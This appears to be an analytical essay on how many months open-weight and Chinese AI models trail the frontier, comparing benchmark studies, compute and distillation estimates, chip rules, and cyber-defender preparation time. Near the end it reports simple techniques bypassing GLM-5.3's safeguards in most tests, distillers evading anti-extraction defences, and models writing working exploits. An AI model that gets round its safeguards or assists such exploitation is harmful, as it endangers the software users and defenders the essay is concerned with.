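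A more basic difficulty is that the private benchmarks also contain less familiar tasks. WeirdML uses unusual machine-learning problems and ARC-AGI uses abstract puzzles, while the public group includes school mathematics and multiple-choice science. Open models could do worse on the private group because they handle unfamiliar tasks badly, even if nobody had tuned them to public tests. All three benchmarks in the researchers' reasoning category, where the lag was longest, are private, so the researchers can't use their data to separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, a user with unfamiliar problems would notice the weakness.

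Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months is evidence against this view, because it comes from METR's private tasks. But METR has tested few open models, so that estimate is also based on little data.

Any correction for holding time is added to these lags. Adding ChinaTalk's two months to the private-test figure would put open models 10 to 12 months behind the best models inside the leading labs. That total is about three times Epoch AI's headline figure, and it depends on eight benchmarks and a personal estimate.

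### Eight months or two for DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a US government testing body in the Department of Commerce. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months. CAISI reads DeepSeek's published benchmark results as placing the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

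CAISI estimated each model's capability from its successes and failures on individual tasks, using a simpler variant of the ECI formula in which every task has the same slope. Each additional 200 points on the resulting scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

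| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% |
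| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and trailed by 14 to 17 points on three. Two of those three, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, are the ones CAISI describes as held out and uncontaminated. This is the pattern one would expect if public tests make trailing developers look closer to the frontier than they are.

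The overall figure depends heavily on two benchmarks, though. CAISI weighted the five fields equally and used only one benchmark each for abstract reasoning and cybersecurity, so those two account for 40% of the weight. It also estimated DeepSeek's cybersecurity score from only some of the tasks.

Part of the eight months may also come from how the lag is counted. CAISI says DeepSeek V4 Pro performs similarly to GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. But the frontier on the ECI hardly moved between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the rule that put Kimi K2.6 five months behind would also put DeepSeek V4 Pro about five months behind if it matched GPT-5. Counting can't explain the whole gap, because CAISI's fitted trend lines for American and Chinese models also show a lead of roughly eight months.

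The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raises a different objection, that CAISI probably has a political agenda. In an earlier release, from 2025, CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned of risks to national security. An agency with that role has some interest in finding a large American lead.

CAISI did take precautions against bias. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, used the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that the model was running properly. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks is more open to criticism than the scores.

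The Decoder also points out that CAISI's chart shows a widening American lead, while the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis shows a fairly constant one. The index is good evidence about the trend but poor evidence about the size of the lag. If public tests overstate Chinese models' capabilities by the same amount every year, an index built largely on those tests will show a steady lag that is always too short.

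The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested the same model, though only on cybersecurity. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a five-month-old Claude model on short tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network, it did worse than another Claude model that was seven months old and had not been at the frontier of cyber capability.

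| Estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's published benchmarks, as CAISI reads them | about 2 months |
| yaroslavvb, on the Intelligence Index | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek's own estimate | 3 to 6 months |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attack | more than 7 months |
| CAISI, five fields | about 8 months |

UK AISI's results don't support a widening lead. The institute found that open models trailed in cybersecurity by six to ten months through most of 2025 and by four to seven months in 2026. It says its setup probably underestimates open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

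### What a single number hides

Averaging the nine scores in CAISI's results hides large differences between the models. The simple mean is 77% for Opus 4.6 and 72% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but DeepSeek V4 Pro matches or beats Opus 4.6 at mathematics and is far worse at abstract puzzles.

In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) makes this argument against composite scores in general. They compress too many weaknesses and margins of error into one metric, and can hide one result that differs dramatically from the rest. When he presented his own team's open models, he argued against averaging the test results at all.

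A few months later, Lambert (2026) objected in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* to treating the distance between open and closed models as one number. His main concern was robustness, meaning how well a model handles work that differs from what its developers prepared it for. Open models were very far behind on unusual tests such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2. They also handled long inputs less well, and users had to restart them more often during long coding sessions. The closed labs were moving into accounting, law and healthcare, where public tests are scarce and good training data is private. He expected open models to struggle to keep up in those fields.

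He thought it naive to dismiss open models' success as mere overfitting to benchmarks, and he knew of many obscure tests on which they did unexpectedly well. He cited Gemini 3, from Google, one of the leaders, as a model with superb benchmark scores but little use in practical agent work. If a leader's scores can mislead in the same way, private tests won't always make the lag look longer.

### Evaluations of Kimi K3

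Kimi K3 came out after both the private-benchmark comparison and CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it made the longer estimates of the lead look out of date. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, and that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months. In Interconnects, Lambert shortened his own estimate from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

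Moonshot's choice of tests helped Kimi K3's results. scaling01 counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement, including 24 for vision or agentic work and none for long inputs or cybersecurity. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 but Fable 5 on only 12. Mowshowitz added that Moonshot ran every test at maximum effort, typically using far more text than Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol would on similar tests.

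Broader measures gave longer lags. scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. On the private FrontierMath benchmark, Kimi K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

The lead was clearest in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The strongest American models gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome, in about 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model in cybersecurity.

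ExploitBench is a public benchmark, so Kimi K3's failure there can't be due to secret questions. The failure fits Lambert's account better, since a model can match the frontier at designing web pages and be well behind it at breaking into software. The assessment was preliminary, and the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so they compared Kimi K3 with what those labs have built, not with what the public can use.

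The institutes did not convert these results into months. Epoch AI did so for open models in October and estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, at the upper end of the range UK AISI gave before Kimi K3's weights were public. Those figures show no sign that the lag in cybersecurity has fallen to the two or three months that general indices show for the latest Kimi models.

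## What keeps followers close, and whether the lag would hold if the pace changed

People often use a measured lag as a forecast. Fist, Khan and colleagues did this in August 2026 in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a paper for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Historical trends put Chinese and open-weight models about eight months behind, so they expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026.

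They were right about general benchmarks. In Raschka's data, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, scores higher than Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos Preview. But they were concerned about cyberattacks, where open models are further behind.

A forecast like this holds as long as the factors that keep followers close persist. By late 2026 that was in doubt, because the leading labs had made their models harder to copy and the US government had restricted chip rentals abroad.

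### What helps and hinders followers

Followers' main handicap is compute, the processing power a lab has for experiments, training and serving users. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) combined.

Followers make up for this in several ways. They do original research, some of which lets them train better models on the same chips. Moonshot says that a new architecture and better training recipes made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into capability. They copy methods that the leaders have already shown to work, which spares them many failed experiments. They also distil, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones.

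Waiting also makes data cheaper. ChinaTalk points out that frontier labs pay a premium for the newest datasets and training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Months later, vendors often sell the same products more widely and for far less. A lab that can wait can get the same training for a tenth of the price.

ChinaTalk calls all the advantages of coming second "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. The term covers distillation, copying, cheaper data, stolen secrets and ideas picked up at parties in San Francisco.

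### From 16 times the compute to a lead of 13 months

IFP has estimated how much two of these forces matter. As ChinaTalk reports, the top US labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, that should give the US labs a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates, from scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its R1 model, that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months.

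80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* adds that distillation is worth as much to Chinese companies as having four times as many chips. Four is two doublings and 16 is four doublings, so half the doublings recover half the months. The figures therefore fit the rule

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio).

Each doubling of the compute ratio corresponds to 3.25 months of lag. This assumes that the frontier's effective compute (raw compute multiplied by gains from better algorithms, data and hardware) doubles every 3.25 months.

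The compute ratio is uncertain. Fist and colleagues, writing for the same institute, put it at about 10. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Chinese executives at a January 2026 conference in Beijing described American infrastructure as 10 to 100 times larger. By the rule above, a ratio of 10 gives a lead of 10.8 months, and a ratio of 100 gives 21.6 months.

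The number of months each doubling is worth is no more certain. Fist and colleagues attribute the current eight-month lead to a tenfold advantage, and cite a US industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months. That would make 15 months for a factor of ten, or 4.5 months per doubling. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. It describes this as half to one generation, where a generation is the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. IFP's 13 months is therefore at the low end of what these sources imply for a sixteenfold advantage.

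The estimate also assumes that both sides devote the same share of their compute to building models. Lambert argues in Interconnects that Chinese labs can devote a larger share to training because they have had fewer users to serve. The advantage this gives them is limited, because Fist and colleagues report that leading companies already use more compute to develop new models than to serve customers. If those two uses account for nearly all of their compute, a Chinese lab that served nobody would gain less than a factor of two. That would cut the ratio from 16 to no less than eight, and the 13 months to no less than 9.75.

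The last assumption is that distillation accounts for the whole difference between the predicted lead and the real one. Subtracting distillation's 6.5 months from the predicted 13 leaves 6.5, the lag that 80,000 Hours reports, so there is no difference left for copying or cheaper data to explain. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole shortens the lag by more than 6.5 months, but it also puts the true lag at nine months. If both estimates are right, compute alone would have to give a lead of more than 15 months.

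Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites Saif Khan as saying that the gap could almost double without distillation. This estimate seems to support IFP's figure but isn't independent of it, because Khan also co-wrote the August report for IFP.

### Which ways of catching up favour the poorer lab

Epoch AI's essay evaluates each way of catching up by whether it helps labs with little compute more than labs with a lot. If a method helps both equally, a tenfold gap in compute stays the same size.

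By this test, followers have no advantage in original research. Scarcity does push them towards efficient designs, and DeepSeek has produced several. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and AI labs use most of their compute for experiments. Richer labs can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some innovations, such as the transformer architecture behind modern language models, also bring larger gains at larger scale.

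Copying better explains why followers stay close, but rich labs can also copy followers by reading their papers and studying their open models. Copying also takes months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would have to train a model with it, which might take three months. MiniMax and Z.ai use more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't eliminated their need for experiments.

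Distillation is the one method that clearly favours followers, because the leaders have no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it cuts the compute needed several-fold, but not tenfold. IFP's estimate of a factor of four is compatible with this, but both estimates rely partly on the same R1 experiments, whose results depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on the mathematics benchmark MATH and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA.

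### Whether distillation is the main driver

Lambert doubts that distillation is what keeps followers close. He thought distillation from closed American models contributed relatively little to Kimi K3, if anything, and that Moonshot was solving many of the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he describes most distillation as rather benign work, in which a lab uses a strong model to clean and refine data it already has. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to the model's architecture and denies that they came from distillation.

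*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from inside the AI company Zyphra, gives a technical reason for the same doubt. Distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point for reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. The large gains come from reinforcement learning, which the follower has to pay for. The essay also suggests that Chinese labs could hire experts to write the data instead, and that they distil mainly because it is far cheaper.

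The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a cycle of distilling and releasing explains a consistent lag of a few months better than independent innovation does. The steady lag is weak evidence for this, because a constant ratio of compute between leaders and followers would also produce one, and Epoch AI thinks that is roughly what has happened.

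ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is a better test. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that it would not distil other companies' models. According to the Hindustan Times article, he acknowledged that this was causing ByteDance to fall behind. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that labs inside large technology companies need distillation least, because they can use data from the parent company's other businesses. If even ByteDance lost ground without distillation, smaller labs would probably lose more.

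So giving up distillation sets followers back, but nobody has measured the size of the setback well. The 6.5-month figure is probably closer to what followers gain from all drafting than to what they gain from distillation alone.

### If the leader accelerates

How a change of pace would affect the lag depends on what causes the lag. By IFP's figures, a follower has a sixteenth of the leader's compute, and distillation raises that to the equivalent of a quarter, which leaves the follower two doublings behind. At 3.25 months per doubling, the lag is 6.5 months. The table shows where a follower would be a year after the frontier doubled its pace, under three different assumptions.

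| Follower's response | Lag after a year | Gap in doublings of effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a quarter of the leader's effective compute | 3.25 months | 2 |
| Copies everything after a fixed 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 4 |
| Continues at its old pace | 9.25 months | 5.7 |

In the first case, the follower benefits from the acceleration as soon as the leader does, for example because a new method spreads quickly to everyone. The lag halves even though the follower has not narrowed the capability gap. In the second, the follower has to wait for each release and then train its own model. In the third, the leader's gains stay private.

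A lag can shrink because the frontier is moving faster. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* quotes a technology executive who took UK AISI's figures to mean that "soon there won't be a gap at all". The midpoint of the institute's range for the lag had fallen from eight months to five and a half. The same fall would occur if the frontier moved about 45% faster and followers kept a constant fraction of its effective compute.

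The measured capability gap between open and closed models has also stayed nearly constant. That fits the first row best, but it mostly reflects a time when labs advanced through methods others could observe and copy, such as reasoning models.

The acceleration METR found at Anthropic is different, because METR attributes most of it to using AI in research. Epoch AI warns that leading labs can run more copies of the best AI systems on their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. Followers also use AI in research, but they have fewer chips and weaker models. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, notes that MiniMax says its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. If AI-assisted research drives the next acceleration, the lag is more likely to grow than to shrink.

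### If the leader slows down

The Hindustan Times article compares Chinese labs to a water-skier, who may at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. On this view, if American labs slowed down, their followers would slow down too.

Suppose the frontier halves its pace. A follower that copies everything 6.5 months late keeps its old pace for another 6.5 months, since it is still copying what the leader did before slowing. Then it slows by half as well. The lag remains 6.5 months, but the capability gap shrinks by half. A follower that didn't need the leader would continue at the old pace, catch up after 13 months and then overtake the leader.

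If the frontier stopped advancing, a follower that learns from leading models through distillation would catch up after about 6.5 months and then have no stronger model to learn from. IFP estimates that the follower would have needed 13 months to get that far on compute alone. It might therefore stall for up to another 6.5 months before its own compute was enough to make further progress. The stall would probably be shorter, because the follower could build on what it had learned from distillation.

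A leader can also slow down by giving up compute. ChinaTalk argues that US labs would lose less ground this way than expected, since each step in capability takes multiplicatively more compute. By IFP's rule, US labs that gave up half their compute would lose 3.25 months of lead. But if distillation is worth a fixed factor of four, that is half of their 6.5-month lead, and giving up three quarters of their compute would erase it. The factor is unlikely to stay fixed, because a follower has less to learn from a leader that is barely ahead. ChinaTalk expects the US labs to lose a chunk of their lead but probably not all of it.

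People at Chinese labs seem to agree that overtaking is harder than following. In January, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it became more original, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. Lambert is less sure. He thinks that, after Kimi K3, most people should consider it more likely that China takes the lead through more efficient training. He also thinks labs trying to catch up may even end up with stronger models than labs trying to invent the next paradigm.

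I would not put much weight on the water-skier comparison beyond the first year of a slowdown.

 
Given longer than that, a follower could build up chips and research of its own.

### If the leader delays releases

Leading labs could also keep developing at full speed but wait longer to release each model. Followers can't distil a model until they have access to it, so later releases would delay distillation.

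The table compares two imaginary followers, both starting 6.5 months behind the leader with no holding time on either side. One learns only from released models, but can't fall more than 13 months behind because its own compute is enough to keep it that close. The other needs no access to the leader's models. The true lag is again the time between finishing dates, and the public lag is the time between release dates.

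| Leader holds models for | True lag, dependent follower | Public lag, dependent follower | True lag, independent follower | Public lag, independent follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 months | 9.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 months | 12.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 months | 13 | 4 | 6.5 | −2.5 |

Each month the leader delays a release adds a month to the dependent follower's true lag and leaves its public lag unchanged, until the follower has lost all the benefit of drafting at about 6.5 months. After that, more delay only shrinks the public lag. Delay doesn't slow the independent follower, which releases an equivalent model first if the leader waits nine months.

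ChinaTalk expects something close to the dependent case, in which delays preserve the true lead and might even widen it. Real followers are probably somewhere in between. A delay stops distillation, but staff still change jobs and talk to one another. Epoch AI also describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which news of a breakthrough alone can persuade other labs to try hard to repeat it. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview gave rivals that news two months before the public could use a comparable model.

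### Whether smaller models converge on larger ones

Gundlach and colleagues theorized in 2025 that "meek models" will inherit the earth, meaning that the gap will eventually close even if leaders keep outspending everyone else. They compared two developers, a leader whose spending on training compute grows exponentially and another whose spending stays constant. Better hardware and algorithms increase both developers' effective compute, but the leader's grows faster.

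Their main measure was validation loss, a model's error in predicting text it hasn't seen. Above a floor that no model can get below, loss falls as a power of effective compute C:

loss = A × C^(−α), with α between 0 and 1.

As C grows, the leader's advantage in loss peaks and then shrinks towards zero, because the losses of both models approach zero.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), some of whom developed the original theory, showed in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that this result depends on the metric. They proved that the gap always closes on a metric with an upper limit, such as a test scored out of 100%. On a metric without a limit, and given some conditions on how smoothly it grows, the gap closes only if the metric rises more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow. On a metric that rises in line with log C, as the ECI roughly does, the gap keeps growing. Time horizons rise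 faster still, as a power of compute.

Two models can converge on one metric but not on another. Suppose a follower fails 10% of tasks and the leader 1%, and both later cut their failure rates tenfold. The difference in success rates shrinks from nine percentage points to 0.9, but the follower still fails ten times as often. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use coding agents. The one who checks the work every few hours and wants it to be correct will eventually notice little difference between the models, while the one who wants to hand over ever longer tasks will keep gaining from the larger model.

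Neither version of the theory predicts a shorter lag in months, because rescaling a metric doesn't change the lag. If the logarithm of the follower's effective compute grows half as fast as the leader's, the follower falls another half month behind every month on any metric that can still measure improvement. The lag then grows without limit, even if the follower's test scores converge on the leader's.

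The theory also describes a developer on a fixed budget, but Moonshot and its rivals have been increasing their spending. For the next year or two, how much compute they can get matters more.

### The restrictions of late 2026

A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, puts the threshold at roughly the equivalent of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Some operators already renting to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and officials will decide case by case. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese companies get more American computing power by renting it than through any other channel.

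The effect will vary between labs. Moonshot prefers to rent computing capacity overseas and, according to a person with knowledge of its operations, could not replace it inside China. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with the Chinese chip designer Huawei on systems that use its processors. Switching to Huawei chips is difficult, and Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek postponed a release after failing to train the model on them.

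Distillation has become harder as well. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that such measures cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says the rate at which its testers recovered hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

Even a cut of that size might leave distillers with enough. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from Claude, while about four billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. A 90% cut would still have left MiniMax with ten billion, but a 99% cut would have left it with only one billion.

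Distillers can also get around the defences. Resellers offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, and a coding agent's actions remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden. Moonshot has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead, according to a source cited by The Business Times. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

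Still, there are signs of delay. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November. Sources told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had partly delayed it, and that the chip rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on a model about a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution predicts that limits on distillation will mainly slow interim releases, while limits on compute will slow flagships, which need large pretraining runs. Z.ai's experience doesn't fully match this prediction, since safeguards against distillation reportedly delayed its flagship while an interim model came out. Chan expects the performance gap to widen in the near term.

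Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests a lag of up to nine months but doesn't explain the figure. IFP's rule gives a rough check. A lag of 6.5 months would grow by 3.25 months if the chip rule halved Chinese labs' compute, and by another 3.25 if the defences reduced the value of distillation from a factor of four to a factor of two. Either change alone would give a lag of almost ten months and both would give 13, but nobody yet knows whether the real effects will be that large.

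The measured lag doesn't show any of this yet. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind at release, but Moonshot finished it before the chip rule took effect. The first real evidence will come from 2027 models.

### What a longer release interval does to the lag

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. According to a source cited by The Business Times, the company expects this six-month interval between major releases to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The source thought Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027.

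A longer interval raises the average standing lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. With regular releases,

average standing lag = lag at release + half the release interval.

Kimi K3 was about three months behind at release. If Moonshot put out a major release every six months and no others in between, its lag would grow from three months just after each release to nine just before the next, and average six. With a release every 12 months, the lag would grow from three months to 15 and average nine. The lag at release would probably grow too, since the lab would have less compute to train with.

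Interim models reduce the effect. Moonshot released K2.6 between K2.5 and K3, and K3.1 Pro after K3. If K3.1 Pro remained its best model until the start of July 2027, the standing lag would reach ten months, counted from the release of Fable 5.1. If K4 arrived in January 2027, on the usual schedule, the lag would peak at about four months.

The lag for open-weight models as a class depends on when any lab releases one that beats K3.1 Pro. A long pause at Moonshot would matter much less if DeepSeek, Z.ai or an American developer released such a model in the meantime. But the chip rule and the defences against distillation affect several Chinese labs at once, so those labs could well be delayed at the same time.

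## Which measure of the lag matters for whom

The best unit for a lag depends on the decision it informs. Someone preparing for a dangerous capability to spread needs the lag in months. Someone who has to test every new model needs it in releases, and someone asking how much worse an older model performs needs it as a capability gap. Converting between these units requires a release interval or a growth rate, and both have changed a lot since 2023.

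### How long defenders have

For people who protect computer systems, the lag that matters is the time between a dangerous capability first appearing and anyone being able to download a model that has it. UK AISI calls this "preparation time", because defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to find and fix weaknesses. A company can ban a user or withdraw a closed model, but once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it, and anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards.

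The clearest case so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Z.ai then announced GLM-5.3, which can also build complete cyberattacks on its own. Z.ai also began with selected security partners (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It held back the weights while it finished its safety work (Abdullahi, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

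| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get access to Mythos Preview | −42 |
| 7 April | Selected defenders get access | 0 |
| 9 June | The public gets a comparable model, Fable 5 | 63 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 129 |
| By 29 September | GLM-5.3 is generally available | 175 at most |

The members of Project Glasswing therefore had between 129 and 175 days. Companies outside the programme had to wait for Fable 5, which left them between 66 and 112 days. A lag measured between public releases describes only the companies outside the programme. Holding a model back gives defenders more time only if the lab shares it with them.

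In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so they have an interest in that comparison. But the US testing body CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity.

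### The six to seven months in cybersecurity

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI on 16 October, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open model on the Cyber ECI, matched the score the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI built this index in June, using a modified version of its usual method to combine about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks.

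The estimate seems to be a standing lag. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare GLM-5.3 with the top closed models of "6-7 months ago". Counting back from October gives mid-March to late April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. If Mythos Preview is the right match, the lag was 129 days when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and 192 days when Epoch AI published its estimate. Defenders have only until the weights appear to prepare, so four to six months is a safer planning figure than six to seven.

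An attacker has to find a weakness and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Most of the benchmarks in the Cyber ECI test exploit writing, so the index is a weaker measure of how well models find weaknesses. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% in Z.ai's own results and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both on ExploitBench. The lag in finding weaknesses may therefore be much shorter than the lag in exploiting them.

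An attacker does not have to find a weakness that somebody else has already revealed. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet shipped them to users. Once a model this capable is available to download, defenders also have to worry about the much shorter delay between publishing a fix and installing it.

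These estimates are little help in predicting what will happen after the next large jump at the frontier. UK AISI warned in July that its range of four to seven months did not predict whether open models would reproduce the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two of the largest it had seen. GLM-5.3 appears to have reproduced them within about six months, so the range seems to have held in this one case.

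A lag in months also doesn't show whether a defender using the best closed model could beat an attacker using the best open one. A direct comparison of capability is more useful for that. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, was probably the best open model for cybersecurity when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.2 ranked below publicly available closed models such as Claude Opus 4.8.

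Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to measure AI models' time horizons for offensive cybersecurity, The Decoder reports. These horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trail the frontier by about 5.7 months. The lag is about one doubling, so open models can handle tasks about half as long as frontier models can.

A factor of two may not protect anyone for long, because attackers can pay for longer runs. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. That increase equals about ten months of progress at the same doubling time. If open models gain as much from extra tokens, an attacker could make up the whole lag by running them longer. UK AISI's tests suggest that extra tokens help only up to a point. In its simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, even though each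 run could use up to 100 million tokens.

### How many models a defender has to test

The workload depends on the number of releases, not the number of months. At the recent average of one main model every 67 days, each of the two fastest labs would release about three in six to seven months. In the 192 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic actually released four main models and OpenAI three.

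Defenders test those models to learn which attacks will soon be possible with a downloaded model. They also have to test open models to learn which attacks are already possible. At least five strong open models were released or announced in the same period: Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. That makes 12 models, or one every 16 days.

From GLM-5 to GLM-5.3, Z.ai released a new model every 61 days on average, about as often as OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, it released GLM-5 on 11 February and GLM-5.2 on 22 June. GLM-5.1 came between them, and GLM-5.3 followed in August.

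Defenders can spend less time on an open model that is weaker at cyberattacks than one already available, though someone has to run enough tests to establish that. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each seem to have surpassed the best earlier open model. For defenders, a generation is best defined as a release that makes new attacks possible, and by that definition the window contained about three.

### When a fixed level becomes cheap or local

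Many users need only a model that is good enough for a particular job, at a price they can pay or on a machine they own. For them, the useful measure of the lag is how long it takes for that level of capability to become available at that price or on that machine.

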